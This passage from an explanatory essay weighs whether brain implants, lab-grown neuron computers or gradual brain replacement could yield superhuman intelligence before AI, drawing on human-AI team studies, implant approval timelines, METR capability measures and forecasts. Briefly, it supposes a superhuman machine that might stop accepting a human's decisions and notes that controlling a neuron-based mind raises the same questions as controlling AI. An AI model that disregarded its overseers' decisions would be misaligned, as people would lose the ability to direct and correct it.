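Making people somewhat faster with an implant wouldn't solve this. niplav points out that if an implant doubles a person's effectiveness at supervising AI, the advantage disappears once the AI becomes twice as capable.

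But this argument holds only if the machine has to keep waiting for the person. Someone who sets a research goal on Monday and reads the results on Friday hardly slows the machine down. She also doesn't need an implant, because she exchanges only a few messages a week with the machine. So the arrangement that best avoids the bottleneck gives her little reason to merge with it.

### Would an implant make a better team?

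An implant could spare people from having to read an AI's advice and type a reply. Supporters of merging might argue that all this evidence comes from partnerships slowed by those steps. Removing them could help in chess under time pressure, but the argument is less convincing for the experiments. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, the AI gave advice and the person made the final decision. People who were bad at identifying fake reviews had the advice in front of them and misjudged when to follow it, which a faster connection wouldn't correct.

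A deeper connection between brain and machine might help the human add something. If a device could detect doubt that a person hadn't noticed or couldn't express, a computer could take that doubt into account when weighing the person's judgement against its own. Researchers could first test how much this helps by asking people to rate their confidence, which needs no surgery.

A very smooth connection could also make the team worse. People learn how far to trust an adviser by tracking when the adviser was right, and that would be much harder for someone who couldn't tell the machine's suggestions from her own thoughts. niplav quotes a 2017 essay in which the writer Tim Urban reports Musk's idea of such a connection. The AI would feel like part of oneself, and a person would say "I got it" even when the AI had found the answer.

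### Where pairs still win

Another reply is that pairs do better on some tasks than the overall average suggests. Results in the meta-analysis varied widely, and sampling error explained only about 2% of the variation. On creative work, such as writing text or making images, pairs averaged 0.19 above the better partner. The confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48, so the true average could be zero, but pairs did significantly better on creative work than on tasks with a fixed set of options.

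The way people and AI divide the work may matter too. Only three experiments assigned each partner separate parts of the task in advance. Their pairs averaged +0.22, again with too few results to rule out zero. Vaccaro and colleagues also had to leave out tasks that a person or an AI could not do alone, though a partnership might be most valuable for those tasks.

This is a good reason to keep studying teams, and it also concerns intelligence. But the pairs would support a merger as the route to superhuman intelligence only if they kept winning after the AI had become much better than people at most of the work. The bird-identification result doesn't show that, because the people in that study were better than the AI.

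People can also know things that the machine doesn't. A doctor may notice that a patient hesitates when asked about drinking. Milford's essay describes systems that fail when someone alters less than 1% of a picture, so an airport guard might recognise a face that an image classifier gets wrong. These contributions make the pair more accurate, and they are most useful when the person's mistakes differ from the machine's. A guard who prevents a rare disaster may be worth including even if he makes the average result slightly worse. But neither person needs to merge with the machine to be useful, because the doctor could tell it what she saw and the guard could press a button.

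### Goals and legal responsibility

People also choose goals and take legal responsibility for decisions, but these are matters of authority. A hospital may have to get a doctor's signature on every diagnosis, even if the AI is more accurate without her. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that the useful comparison is between a person with AI and a person without it when law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. The pair does well by that measure, but the hospital keeps the doctor because someone has to answer for the decision, whether or not she improves it.

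The human might still choose the goals, even if the machine supplied the intelligence needed to reach them. A town council can decide that a bridge should carry bicycles as well as cars without knowing how to calculate the load. Its decision determines what the engineers build but doesn't make them better at engineering. A person merged with a superhuman machine might have the same role, if the machine continued to accept her decisions.

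## Could lab-grown neurons or gradual replacement of the brain do better?

Lab-grown neurons and gradual replacement avoid the main weakness of a faster link between brain and computer, because they change the part that does the thinking. But neither is likely to produce superhuman intelligence before AI does. Neurons on chips can already learn simple tasks, but these systems are tiny compared with a brain. Replacing a brain piece by piece would take far more advanced technology than we have today, and most of the gain would come after all the living tissue had been replaced.

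### How neurons in a dish play Pong

Researchers connect neurons to a computer by growing them in a thin layer, called a culture, on a chip covered in electrodes. The electrodes stimulate the cells and record their activity. Software turns events in a simulated world into electrical pulses, and turns the cells' response into an action in that world. The outcome of the action determines the next pulses. Strictly speaking, this merges brain cells with a machine, but it doesn't make any person more intelligent.

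Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) used this method in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* to have cultured neurons play a simple version of the arcade game Pong. Some chips held about 800,000 cells from mouse embryo brains, and others held up to about a million human cells grown from stem cells. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position through the location and rate of their pulses. Activity in one region of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in another moved it down.

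To train the cells to hit the ball, Kagan and colleagues relied on the free energy principle, a theory that predicts neurons will change their activity to make their input more predictable. After a hit, all the electrodes gave the same regular burst for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the cells received four seconds of unpredictable pulses, and the ball set off again in a random direction.

In 20-minute sessions, both mouse and human cultures hit the ball more times in a row during the last 15 minutes than during the first five. In those last 15 minutes, they also outperformed all three kinds of control: chips without cells, cultures that moved the paddle without any signal about the ball, and a simulation driven by random noise. None of the controls improved. In a further experiment, cultures that received the ball's position but no feedback didn't improve either, which is good evidence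 that the feedback caused the learning.

The improvement was reliable but modest. If the test compared early and late play within each session, the average gain was about 0.6 standard deviations for mouse cells (6.15/√101) and 0.9 for human cells (10.44/√138). The human figure overstates the benefit, because those cultures started out worse than the controls and part of their gain was catching up. The 138 human sessions also came from only 11 cultures, so they were not independent.

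The cultures played Pong poorly. Kagan and colleagues counted anything over three hits in a row as a long rally, and Scientific American noted that Google DeepMind's AI had mastered the game many years earlier. The cultures also seemed to relearn the game in each session, with no robust improvement from day to day.

### The dispute over "sentient"

Kagan and colleagues described the cultures' behaviour as intelligent and sentient in their conclusion. They defined "sentient" as "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, whereas most people use the word to mean able to feel. Thirty scientists objected to the description in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023).

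The experimenters replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023) that they had used "sentience" in a technical and deliberately modest sense, and proposed that future papers include glossaries. The cultures may well be sentient by the experimenters' definition, but the experiment gives no evidence that they feel anything. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones described the results better, in comments published by the Science Media Centre, as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

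The answer matters a great deal for how people should treat such cultures, but much less for whether they could become superhumanly intelligent, which depends on how far their learning can improve.

### From Pong to Doom

Cortical Labs, the Melbourne company behind the Pong experiment, now sells the CL1, a computer containing living human neurons. The company introduced it in March 2025 with about 200,000 neurons, a quarter of the number in the Pong prototype, according to the Czech newspaper report *Lidské mozkové buňky ve zkumavce se naučily slavnou videohru Doom*. Jacobs reports in *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* that the cells live for up to six months and that the machine has 59 electrodes, which works out to about one for every 3,400 neurons.

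An independent developer trained a CL1 to play the 1993 shooting game Doom. Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs said the cells play like a beginner who has never seen a computer, and that they die a lot in the game but are learning.

Cortical Labs and Honda's research institute ran a more careful test. In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) had cultures navigate a simulated grid by following a signal that changed like the strength of a smell. Over 4,000 hours, they tried about 1,300 ways of translating between the software and the cells and found 12 that consistently led to learning. Using these, and with the same amount of practice, the cultures did better than DQN agents, a standard kind of program that learns by trial and error.

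This is the best evidence that living neurons can learn from little experience. But software can usually practise in a simulated world much faster than real time, so holding both to the same amount of practice severely restricts only the program. The comparison also leaves out the 4,000-hour search that preceded it. If each new task needs a similar search, it will be hard to benefit from needing less practice. The search also shows that writing information to neurons remains a problem even when they are in a dish.

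In October 2026 Cortical Labs announced HIVE, which connects 15 CL1s. *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the linked units divided tasks between them and became more accurate and efficient. This matters more than getting neurons to play another video game, because a route to superhuman intelligence would need performance to keep rising as engineers added neurons. But a single increase from one unit to 15 can't show how long the rise would continue.

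### Organoid intelligence

Thomas Hartung and his colleagues want to use three-dimensional brain organoids instead of flat cultures, in a programme they call organoid intelligence. The workshop report *First Organoid Intelligence (OI) workshop to form an OI community* describes the aim as connecting organoids to computers so that the organoids can take in information, store it and carry out tasks.

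A third dimension allows many more connections, but it makes the cells harder to supply with oxygen and nutrients. Organoids lack the blood vessels that run throughout a brain, so cells deep inside them can run short. *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence*, a 2024 paper by Hartung, Morales Pantoja and Smirnova, reports that researchers are developing systems of tiny channels to replace the missing vessels.

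Organoids have already helped with a recognisable computing task. *Opportunities and Challenges of Brain-on-a-Chip Interfaces* describes Brainoware, a 2023 system that used an organoid for speech recognition. It relied on reservoir computing, in which a network turns each input into a complicated pattern of activity and a separate program learns to interpret the pattern. The network itself needs no training. A laboratory in Nebraska has used the same method with the CL1, and one of its researchers says that it cut the time needed to learn the racing game Mario Kart from days to minutes, according to the Turkish newspaper report *Bilim insanları peşine düştü... İnsanların yerini yapay zeka alacak!*

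The method is practical, but the learning happens in the ordinary software, so a good score doesn't show that the tissue learned anything.

### Neuron numbers and energy

*The Biological Data Center* (2026), a Nexithon Technologies blog post, reports 120 CL1s at a site in Melbourne and 20 in a rack in Singapore. The table compares these systems with a human brain, using Bostrom's round figure of 100 billion neurons.

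| System | Neurons | Share of a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| One CL1 | 200,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| HIVE, 15 linked CL1s | 3 million | 1 in 33,000 |
| All 140 CL1s in Melbourne and Singapore, if someone linked them | 28 million | 1 in 3,600 |

Going from HIVE to as many neurons as one human brain has would take about 15 doublings, or 15 years at one doubling a year. Even then, the result would lack the brain's structure and a person's education. A superhuman system might need fewer neurons than a whole brain, since it could leave out those that run a body, but nobody knows how many fewer.

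Supporters put more weight on energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and Cortical Labs says on its website that its systems need minimal energy and training data to master complex tasks. Jacobs reports that a rack of 30 CL1s uses 850 to 1,000 watts, or about 30 watts each. So one CL1 uses more power than a human brain, with 1/500,000 as many neurons. Matching the brain's neuron count with today's CL1s would take roughly 15 megawatts.

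That comparison understates the cells' efficiency, because much of the power presumably goes to pumps, heating and electronics, which more cells could share in a larger system. But a living brain's low power use doesn't show that a machine built around neurons will be efficient. Nexithon Technologies points out that nobody has published a comparison of neurons and ordinary chips doing the same task.

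Even a large energy saving would lower the cost of thinking without improving its quality. It could put neurons ahead only if electricity limited AI but not them. With ordinary chips, a company can also copy a trained AI onto thousands of machines, which may matter more than saving energy. When a culture of neurons dies after six months, nobody has a way to copy what it learned into the next one.

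### Adding organoids to a person's brain

Growing neurons on a chip does not make the chip's owner more intelligent. Kitamura proposes connecting organoids to a person's own brain, partly because of the limit on implants in Kitamura's model. This is more promising than a faster link, because an organoid might be able to learn alongside a brain even if it is useless alone.

In Kitamura's model, added tissue can increase a person's capacity without limit, as hardware can, but it also puts the person's identity at risk. This risk is zero without added tissue and rises with the amount added. Kitamura therefore favours a hybrid, in which hardware supplies part of the extra capacity. Someone who wanted ten times her natural capacity would have to add nine brains' worth of tissue. If hardware supplied half of the extra capacity, she would need only four and a half, and the risk would be lower.

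The hybrid mostly postpones the problem. The limit on consent still applies to the hardware, so she would have to keep adding tissue as AI improved, and the risk to her identity would keep growing.

The model also leaves out most of the engineering. Nine brains' worth of tissue won't fit inside a skull, so it would need its own supply of nutrients and a connection to the brain. Electrodes would bring back the difficulties of reading and writing neural signals, while nerve fibres would have to be made to grow to the right places. The tissue would then have to mature and learn. In the Pong study, human cells grown by one method took 73 days to show synchronised bursts of activity, and a child's brain needs many years of education.

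Kitamura reports no experiments and acknowledges that integrating organoids and implants into a human brain is a task for future research. Kitamura also leaves open how quickly the technology would have to develop to keep up with AI, the most important number for judging which comes first.

### Replacing the brain piece by piece

The philosopher David Chalmers expects that adding to the brain won't be enough to match the speed and capacity of machines. In *The Singularity* (2010), excerpted as *Mind Uploading* (2014), he argued that to match them we "will probably have to dispense with our biological core entirely". As long as living neurons do part of the work, their speed limits the rest of the system.

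He describes one way to do it gradually. A tiny device attaches itself to a neuron and learns to simulate its behaviour. Once the simulation is good enough, the device takes the neuron's place and passes the processing to a computer by radio. It then moves on to the next neuron, until only an emulation is left.

Gradual replacement has a drawback as a way to merge brains with machines. Engineers can't speed up the system while part of the brain is alive, because faster components would disrupt the neurons around them. The gain in speed therefore comes only after the last living neurons are replaced, when the merger has ended. Engineers could improve some components in other ways during the replacement, but they would need to know how to improve a brain, not just how to copy its neurons.

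The scale is also daunting. Chalmers imagines replacing 1% of a brain each month for 100 months. For a brain of 100 billion neurons, the devices would have to learn the behavior of about 380 neurons every second and replace them, for more than eight years. Today's implants record activity from neurons but don't replace them.

Chalmers notes that many people expect emulation from a frozen, sliced brain to work before gradual replacement does. That seems right, because a frozen brain doesn't have to keep working during the procedure. By the time anyone could replace a living brain neuron by neuron, engineers could probably already emulate dead brains and speed up the emulations. The first superhuman intelligence of this kind would then come from an emulation that was never part of a merger.

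### Would the original person survive?

In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider objects that a person who replaced their brain might not survive the process, because the resulting enhanced being could have all their memories and still be somebody else.

Chalmers gives an argument for this worry. Suppose a scanner copies Dave's brain into a computer without harming him. There are now two conscious beings, the original (BioDave) and the upload (DigiDave), and it is natural to say that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. If the scanner had destroyed Dave's brain, the computer would contain the same thing, so it is hard to see why DigiDave would then be Dave.

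Gradual replacement is the best reply. Suppose 1% of Dave's brain is replaced each month. After the first month, he is surely still Dave. The same seems true after the second, and if no single step ends his life, he is still Dave after the hundredth. Anyone who denies this has to say that replacing some small part kills him, or that he survives less and less with each step. Chalmers adds that Dave could stay awake throughout, with a single unbroken stream of consciousness, and considers this an extremely strong basis for saying the same person continues.

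The argument's weak point is that many small changes can add up to a large one. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing enough of them does. The argument also assumes that the new components preserve consciousness. Chalmers finds it implausible that Dave's experience would fade while he kept insisting that nothing had changed. But a Dave without any experience would insist on the same thing, so his answers couldn't settle the question for him or his friends.

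Philosophers are divided on closely related cases. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 philosophers about a machine that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. 38% leaned towards calling this survival and 31% towards calling it death. Chalmers hesitates over sudden uploading but would be happy to upload gradually if the alternative was to remain in an increasingly slow biological body.

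Schneider's objection counts against the usual motive for replacement. People who want to merge usually hope to become superhuman themselves, and those who suspect they would die in the process have good reason to refuse. The objection doesn't affect whether replacement could produce superhuman intelligence, since a brilliant copy of Dave would be just as brilliant whether or not it was Dave.

### Which has the better chance of beating AI?

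Lab-grown neurons have a better chance than gradual replacement, though a small one. Researchers can test them without operating on anyone, discard the failures and try hundreds of designs a year. Kagan and colleagues suggested in 2022 that general intelligence built from living neurons might, in theory, arrive before artificial general intelligence, because biology is so efficient. Since then, neuron cultures have progressed from playing Pong to playing Doom, though badly, while AI has advanced far more.

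*Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that AI below human level might speed up biological research enough for a brain-like superintelligence to come first. One commenter replied that the general consensus was that neither uploading nor good brain extensions would arrive before human-level AI, but had no citations to hand. The suggestion also depends on AI that can transform neuroscience but not AI research, even though AI research doesn't have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover.

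If neurons on chips did prove the better route, they would merge only tissue and hardware, creating a new mind rather than enhancing an existing person's. Controlling that mind would raise much the same questions as controlling AI. An organoid joined to someone's brain would be closer to what supporters of merging want, but it would face both the problems of growing neurons in a dish and those of surgery.

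Two results would justify more optimism about living neurons. One is a culture that retains its training for months and can pass it on to a replacement culture. The other is performance that keeps climbing steeply as the number of linked neurons rises from 3 million to 300 million.

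## Which is likely to come first, a superhuman merger or superhuman AI?

Superhuman AI will probably come first. An AI company can train, test and replace a model within months, whereas a new brain implant takes years to go from first patient to approval. None of the implants now in trials is meant to make anyone more intelligent. Forecasts for superhuman AI differ by more than twenty years, but even the late ones leave little time to develop a merger that nobody yet knows how to build. A merger could still come first if AI development stopped for decades while brain research continued.

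### From animal tests to healthy users

A company first puts an implant into animals to test whether the hardware works and how much it damages tissue. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must then permit a trial in people, which usually begins with an early feasibility study of a few patients. If that goes well, the company runs a larger pivotal trial to show that the device is safe and useful, and then applies to sell it. The company spends much of this time waiting to see whether anything goes wrong in the patients.

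Implants that got through this process took roughly six to ten years to go from human trials to approval. A French team began treating tremor with deep brain stimulation in 1987, and the FDA approved the treatment in 1997. NeuroPace began a feasibility trial of its epilepsy implant in 2004 and won approval in 2013. The Argus II, which gave some blind people crude vision, went from its main trial in 2007 to approval in 2013, under an exemption for rare conditions that doesn't require full proof of effectiveness. BCI Intel (2026), an anonymous website that tracks the industry, gives a similar range of 5 to 10 years and puts the earliest realistic approval of an implant for paralysis at 2028 to 2030.

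Synchron, which puts its electrodes in a blood vessel, shows how long the early stages can last. Fortune (July 2021) reported that the company had permission for its first US feasibility study. Three years later, Citeline's *Synchron Announces Positive Results From Stentrode BCI Study, Plans For Pivotal Study* (2024) gave results for six patients followed for a year. In 2026, Synchron's competitor Paradromics listed the company as having recently started another feasibility study.

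Neuralink has moved faster. The FDA rejected its first application in 2022, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Expands Human Trials As 12 Patients Clock 15,000 Hours*. The company began recruiting in September 2023 and operated on Arbaugh in January 2024. On 25 November 2026 it announced that it had permission for LINK, which it describes as the first US pivotal trial of an implantable BCI. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) notes that Neuralink hasn't said how many people will take part. If recruitment, follow-up and review take three or four more years, approval will come around 2030, six years after the first operation.

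That approval would cover patients with ALS who want to control a computer. Contrary Research, which writes reports for investors, says that Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for enhancement once the device has a consistent safety record. But an implant that improved reasoning would need its own animal studies and clinical trials, which haven't started because nobody has a design to test.

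### What slows down each new version

Neuralink has had a little over 30 participants in nearly three years, or about one a month. This slows the search for a working design, because every test of new electrodes in a human brain requires an operation on a volunteer, and nobody can operate on a thousand people to compare designs. If engineers already had a working design, the small number of participants wouldn't matter, since the first superhuman merger needs only one person.

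A deeper merger might also require long training. Today's speech decoders can work after half an hour of examples because the software does most of the learning. If the brain had to learn to use an added part, as children learn to read, researchers might need years to find out whether a design had worked, and hiring more staff wouldn't speed this up much.

Upgrades are easy when they involve only software. Neuralink set its latest cursor record with better software on an existing implant. Regulators are also making some changes easier. HospiMedica's *FDA Approval Clears Path for BCI Integration with Personal Computing Devices* (2026) describes an FDA letter that lets Paradromics connect its implant to new laptops, tablets and phones without seeking approval for each one.

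The electrodes are much harder to replace. Someone who received 1,024 of them in 2026 would need another operation to get 3,000, which would put the same tissue at risk again. An early user may also be stuck with old hardware if the company drops the product. Second Sight stopped supporting its Argus II eye implant, and some users were left with devices that nobody would repair.

Seven years from the first patient to approval is therefore a fair estimate for one product, but researchers can try something new sooner. They can change a design between patients in the same study, as Neuralink did after Arbaugh's threads came loose, and start testing the next device before the FDA has approved the previous one.

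### Why AI cycles are shorter

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers. A company can copy the file onto thousands of computers, and every copy immediately has the same skills. If a new version fails, engineers can go back to the old one, and if a design reaches its limits, they can train a different one from scratch. A surgeon operating on a brain has to preserve the patient's memories and health, a constraint that engineers don't face when they replace a model.

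Testing is quick for the same reason. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that since May 2024 they have made 82 recorded improvements, which cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. Most of their effort went into ideas that didn't work, but they lost little more than time on each one. Over roughly the same period, Neuralink operated on its first thirty or so people and kept the same number of electrodes in its implant.

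The speedrun uses a very small model, and frontier systems take far longer to train. Even so, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Those dates come from an investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

AI can also help build its successor. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that if a model takes over much of the coding and experimenting, the next model arrives sooner and can take over more, which speeds up the one after that. Vinge expected the same compounding from amplified people, but the designers of an implant would have to undergo surgery, learn to use the device, and then wait for the next trial, which would slow each round.

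### Yudkowsky's argument

Vinge thought it easier to improve a working brain than to build a mind. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter drafted in 2006 for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that superhuman AI was more likely to come first. He pointed out that evolution did not design the brain to be modified. Its parts work together within narrow limits, and a small chemical change can cause serious mental illness. Anyone enhancing a person has to improve this system while it is running and keep the person sane throughout.

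He compares the task to building a jumbo jet by enlarging a living bird, which has to survive in reasonable comfort and be able to fly at every intermediate stage. Starting with something that already flies doesn't remove the need to learn aerodynamics. Building the jet from scratch is hard, but it is easier than enlarging the bird, and afterwards the builders might know enough to improve the bird.

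The argument is stronger against large changes to the brain than against an addition that leaves the existing parts alone. Cochlear implants, which send sound signals to the nerve of the inner ear, work well because the brain adapts to them, even though it didn't evolve to use them. If an exocortex could rely on the same adaptability, it would be closer to an addition than to a redesign of the brain. Nobody has shown that adaptation can go far enough to produce superhuman intelligence, but the comparison with enlarging a bird to the size of a jet doesn't rule it out.

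The builders of today's AI don't understand intelligence the way the jet's builders understood flight. Yudkowsky expected this to be a serious problem, but engineers have made very capable models anyway. Their success undermines part of his reasoning but supports his conclusion.

The easier route doesn't always come first. A government could ban it, or investors could put all their money into the harder one. Neither has happened in the 2020s.

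### How long a task can AI complete?

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, which compares a model's success on tasks with how long people took to do them. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. On the original set of tasks, this horizon doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

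In 2026 the leading models became too capable for the existing tests. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus reports a 50% horizon of up to 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the tasks are all in software. The model's 80% horizon is about 4 hours. On 20 November 2026 METR published a new set of much longer, more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

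The new tasks revealed a large weakness. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Superhuman intelligence requires skill both at tasks that can be checked quickly, such as writing code, and at tasks like choosing a research direction, where the value of a choice may take years to become clear. Companies train AI by rewarding correct answers, which works well for the first kind of task but much less well for the second.

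The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. Every version of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%, though a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

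AI does less well on real work inside AI companies than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates from the companies' own records that AI completes 80% of real research tasks only if they would take a person no more than about 9 minutes at Google or 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is 33 times shorter than the benchmark trend implies. If it were also doubling every four months, it would reach the level the trend implies now in about 20 months (log₂ 33 ≈ 5 doublings). Naam's more important claim is that performance on real tasks has been growing much more slowly than that.

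OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed by themselves rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI says people remain central to the work.

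These are large gains in seven months, by systems that still fail more often than they succeed at an afternoon's work.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most influential recent evidence comes from METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic. METR found that scores on Anthropic's internal index of AI ability had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

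Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who says AI is speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

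If METR is right, AI must be making researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. A model's ability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and how efficiently its algorithms use that power. Suppose more computing power and better algorithms each used to add one unit of progress a year. To double the total to four units while computing power still adds one, better algorithms must add three. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times the old pace.

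Better algorithms require both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress increases with the square root of the researchers' work. Doubling the pace then takes 4 times as much work, and tripling it takes 9 times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises her rough estimate to 10 times. Anthropic staff who used the best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive. The two figures are surprisingly close, but one depends on a simple model and the other on informal polls.

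Cotra says that a naive extrapolation of this feedback leads to extreme superintelligence within a year. The feedback might not continue, because researchers could run short of computing power for experiments and AI may stay poor at the judgement that METR's new tasks require. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress, though its measurement applies best to well-specified tasks.

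### Forecasts that disagree

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, moved its dates sharply earlier after the METR report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose to keep over the best human research team in the world if it could have only one. They give a 35–65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which beats the best human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028.

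In August, the most bullish member of the group had given a 50% chance of the AI researcher arriving before 2029. The forecast moved by more than a year in three months, largely because of a report with its main evidence removed, so it isn't a good basis for naming a particular year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the consensus even in the community most worried about AI is that extreme risks are a few years away.

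Other forecasters are more cautious. In late July 2026, the forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, was that the first "general AI system" would arrive in October 2032. Among other things, such a system must pass a long conversation test against expert judges and direct a robot that assembles a model car. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction). It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median dates, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

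| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Zvi | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Metaculus | General AI, including robotics | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
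| Experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. A system could replace AI researchers long before it could outperform every kind of professional or assemble a model car. None of these milestones is the same as superhuman intelligence, though top-expert-dominating AI is close. The later forecasts also came before METR's November reports, and the Forecasting Research Institute has said that its median expert is probably underestimating progress.

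Most forecasts for implants concern medical approval, not intelligence. Kurzweil's date for linking brains to the cloud assumes help from superhuman AI, and the trend in recording neurons doesn't measure intelligence. Even if experts are right that superhuman AI will arrive in 2050, a merger would have 24 years to come first, enough for about three seven-year device cycles. The first cycle would probably go to devices that help patients speak or move a cursor.

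### Twenty-one doublings

If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it doubles 21 times (84 months ÷ 4) in the roughly seven years one implant takes to get from its first patient to approval. Those doublings multiply the time horizon by about two million (2²¹). A 10% error in the doubling time would change the number of doublings only to somewhere between 19 and 23.

This comparison shows that AI developers get many more chances to improve their product, but it can't be used to predict when superhuman AI will arrive. Starting from an 80% horizon of 4 hours, 21 doublings would bring it to more than 4,000 working years. Nobody has tasks that long to test AI on, and no exponential trend continues forever. If the doubling time lengthened to a year, there would be only seven doublings in the same seven years.

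No one knows how many doublings are needed, either. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months and tried to work out when AI could replace a company's programmers. Kokotajlo had thought this would take an 80% horizon of three years, but after a single impressive model he cut the requirement to one year. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, said it was unclear which finite horizon, if any, would be enough. A model might complete very long programming tasks and still be unable to choose a good research question.

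The two processes also improve different things. A longer time horizon isn't a proportional increase in intelligence, and an implant's software can improve during its seven years. The example matters because a merger probably needs several generations of hardware, each building on what researchers learned from the last. It would be misleading if a single implant could make someone superhumanly intelligent, because then one cycle would be enough.

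### AI might speed up brain research

AI could shorten the wait for a merger. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI might fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and neuroscience into 5 to 10 years. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman imagined researchers going from a major materials breakthrough one year to high-bandwidth brain–computer interfaces the next.

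Amodei also says that experiments limit the gain because cells take time to grow and trials take time to run. Suppose four of an implant's seven years are spent recruiting patients and watching them recover, and three are spent on design and analysis. AI that did the design and analysis ten times as fast would reduce the total only to 4.3 years. Better simulations might allow shorter trials, but regulators would want evidence that the simulations were accurate before relying on them.

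The powerful AI that Amodei describes is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, and it runs in millions of copies. If fast progress in neuroscience depends on such AI, AI will already be close to superhuman, or past it, when that progress begins. A merger would then come sooner, but more likely as a result of superhuman AI than as a route to it. If Amodei and Altman are right, people alive today may well get to use an interface that merges brain and machine.

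Weaker AI could also help bring about a merger. Neuralink already uses it to interpret brain signals, and it might soon find patterns in neural recordings that people have missed. But this would favour a merger only if AI sped up brain research more than AI research. So far it seems to be speeding up AI research more, because that consists largely of writing code and running experiments on computers, which AI handles best.

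### A pause would have to be very long

In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call, while Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and President Donald Trump disagreed. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, to allow time to make AI safe. A pause would also give implants time to develop.

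How long AI development would have to pause for a merger to come first depends on the gap between their arrival dates. Suppose that, without a pause, superhuman AI would arrive in 2032 and a superhuman merger in 2060. A two-year pause would delay the AI to 2034, still before the merger. The merger would come first only if the pause lasted more than 28 years and held in every country that could build such an AI. The pause would have to be even longer if companies kept building better chips during it, because AI could then advance unusually fast once it ended.

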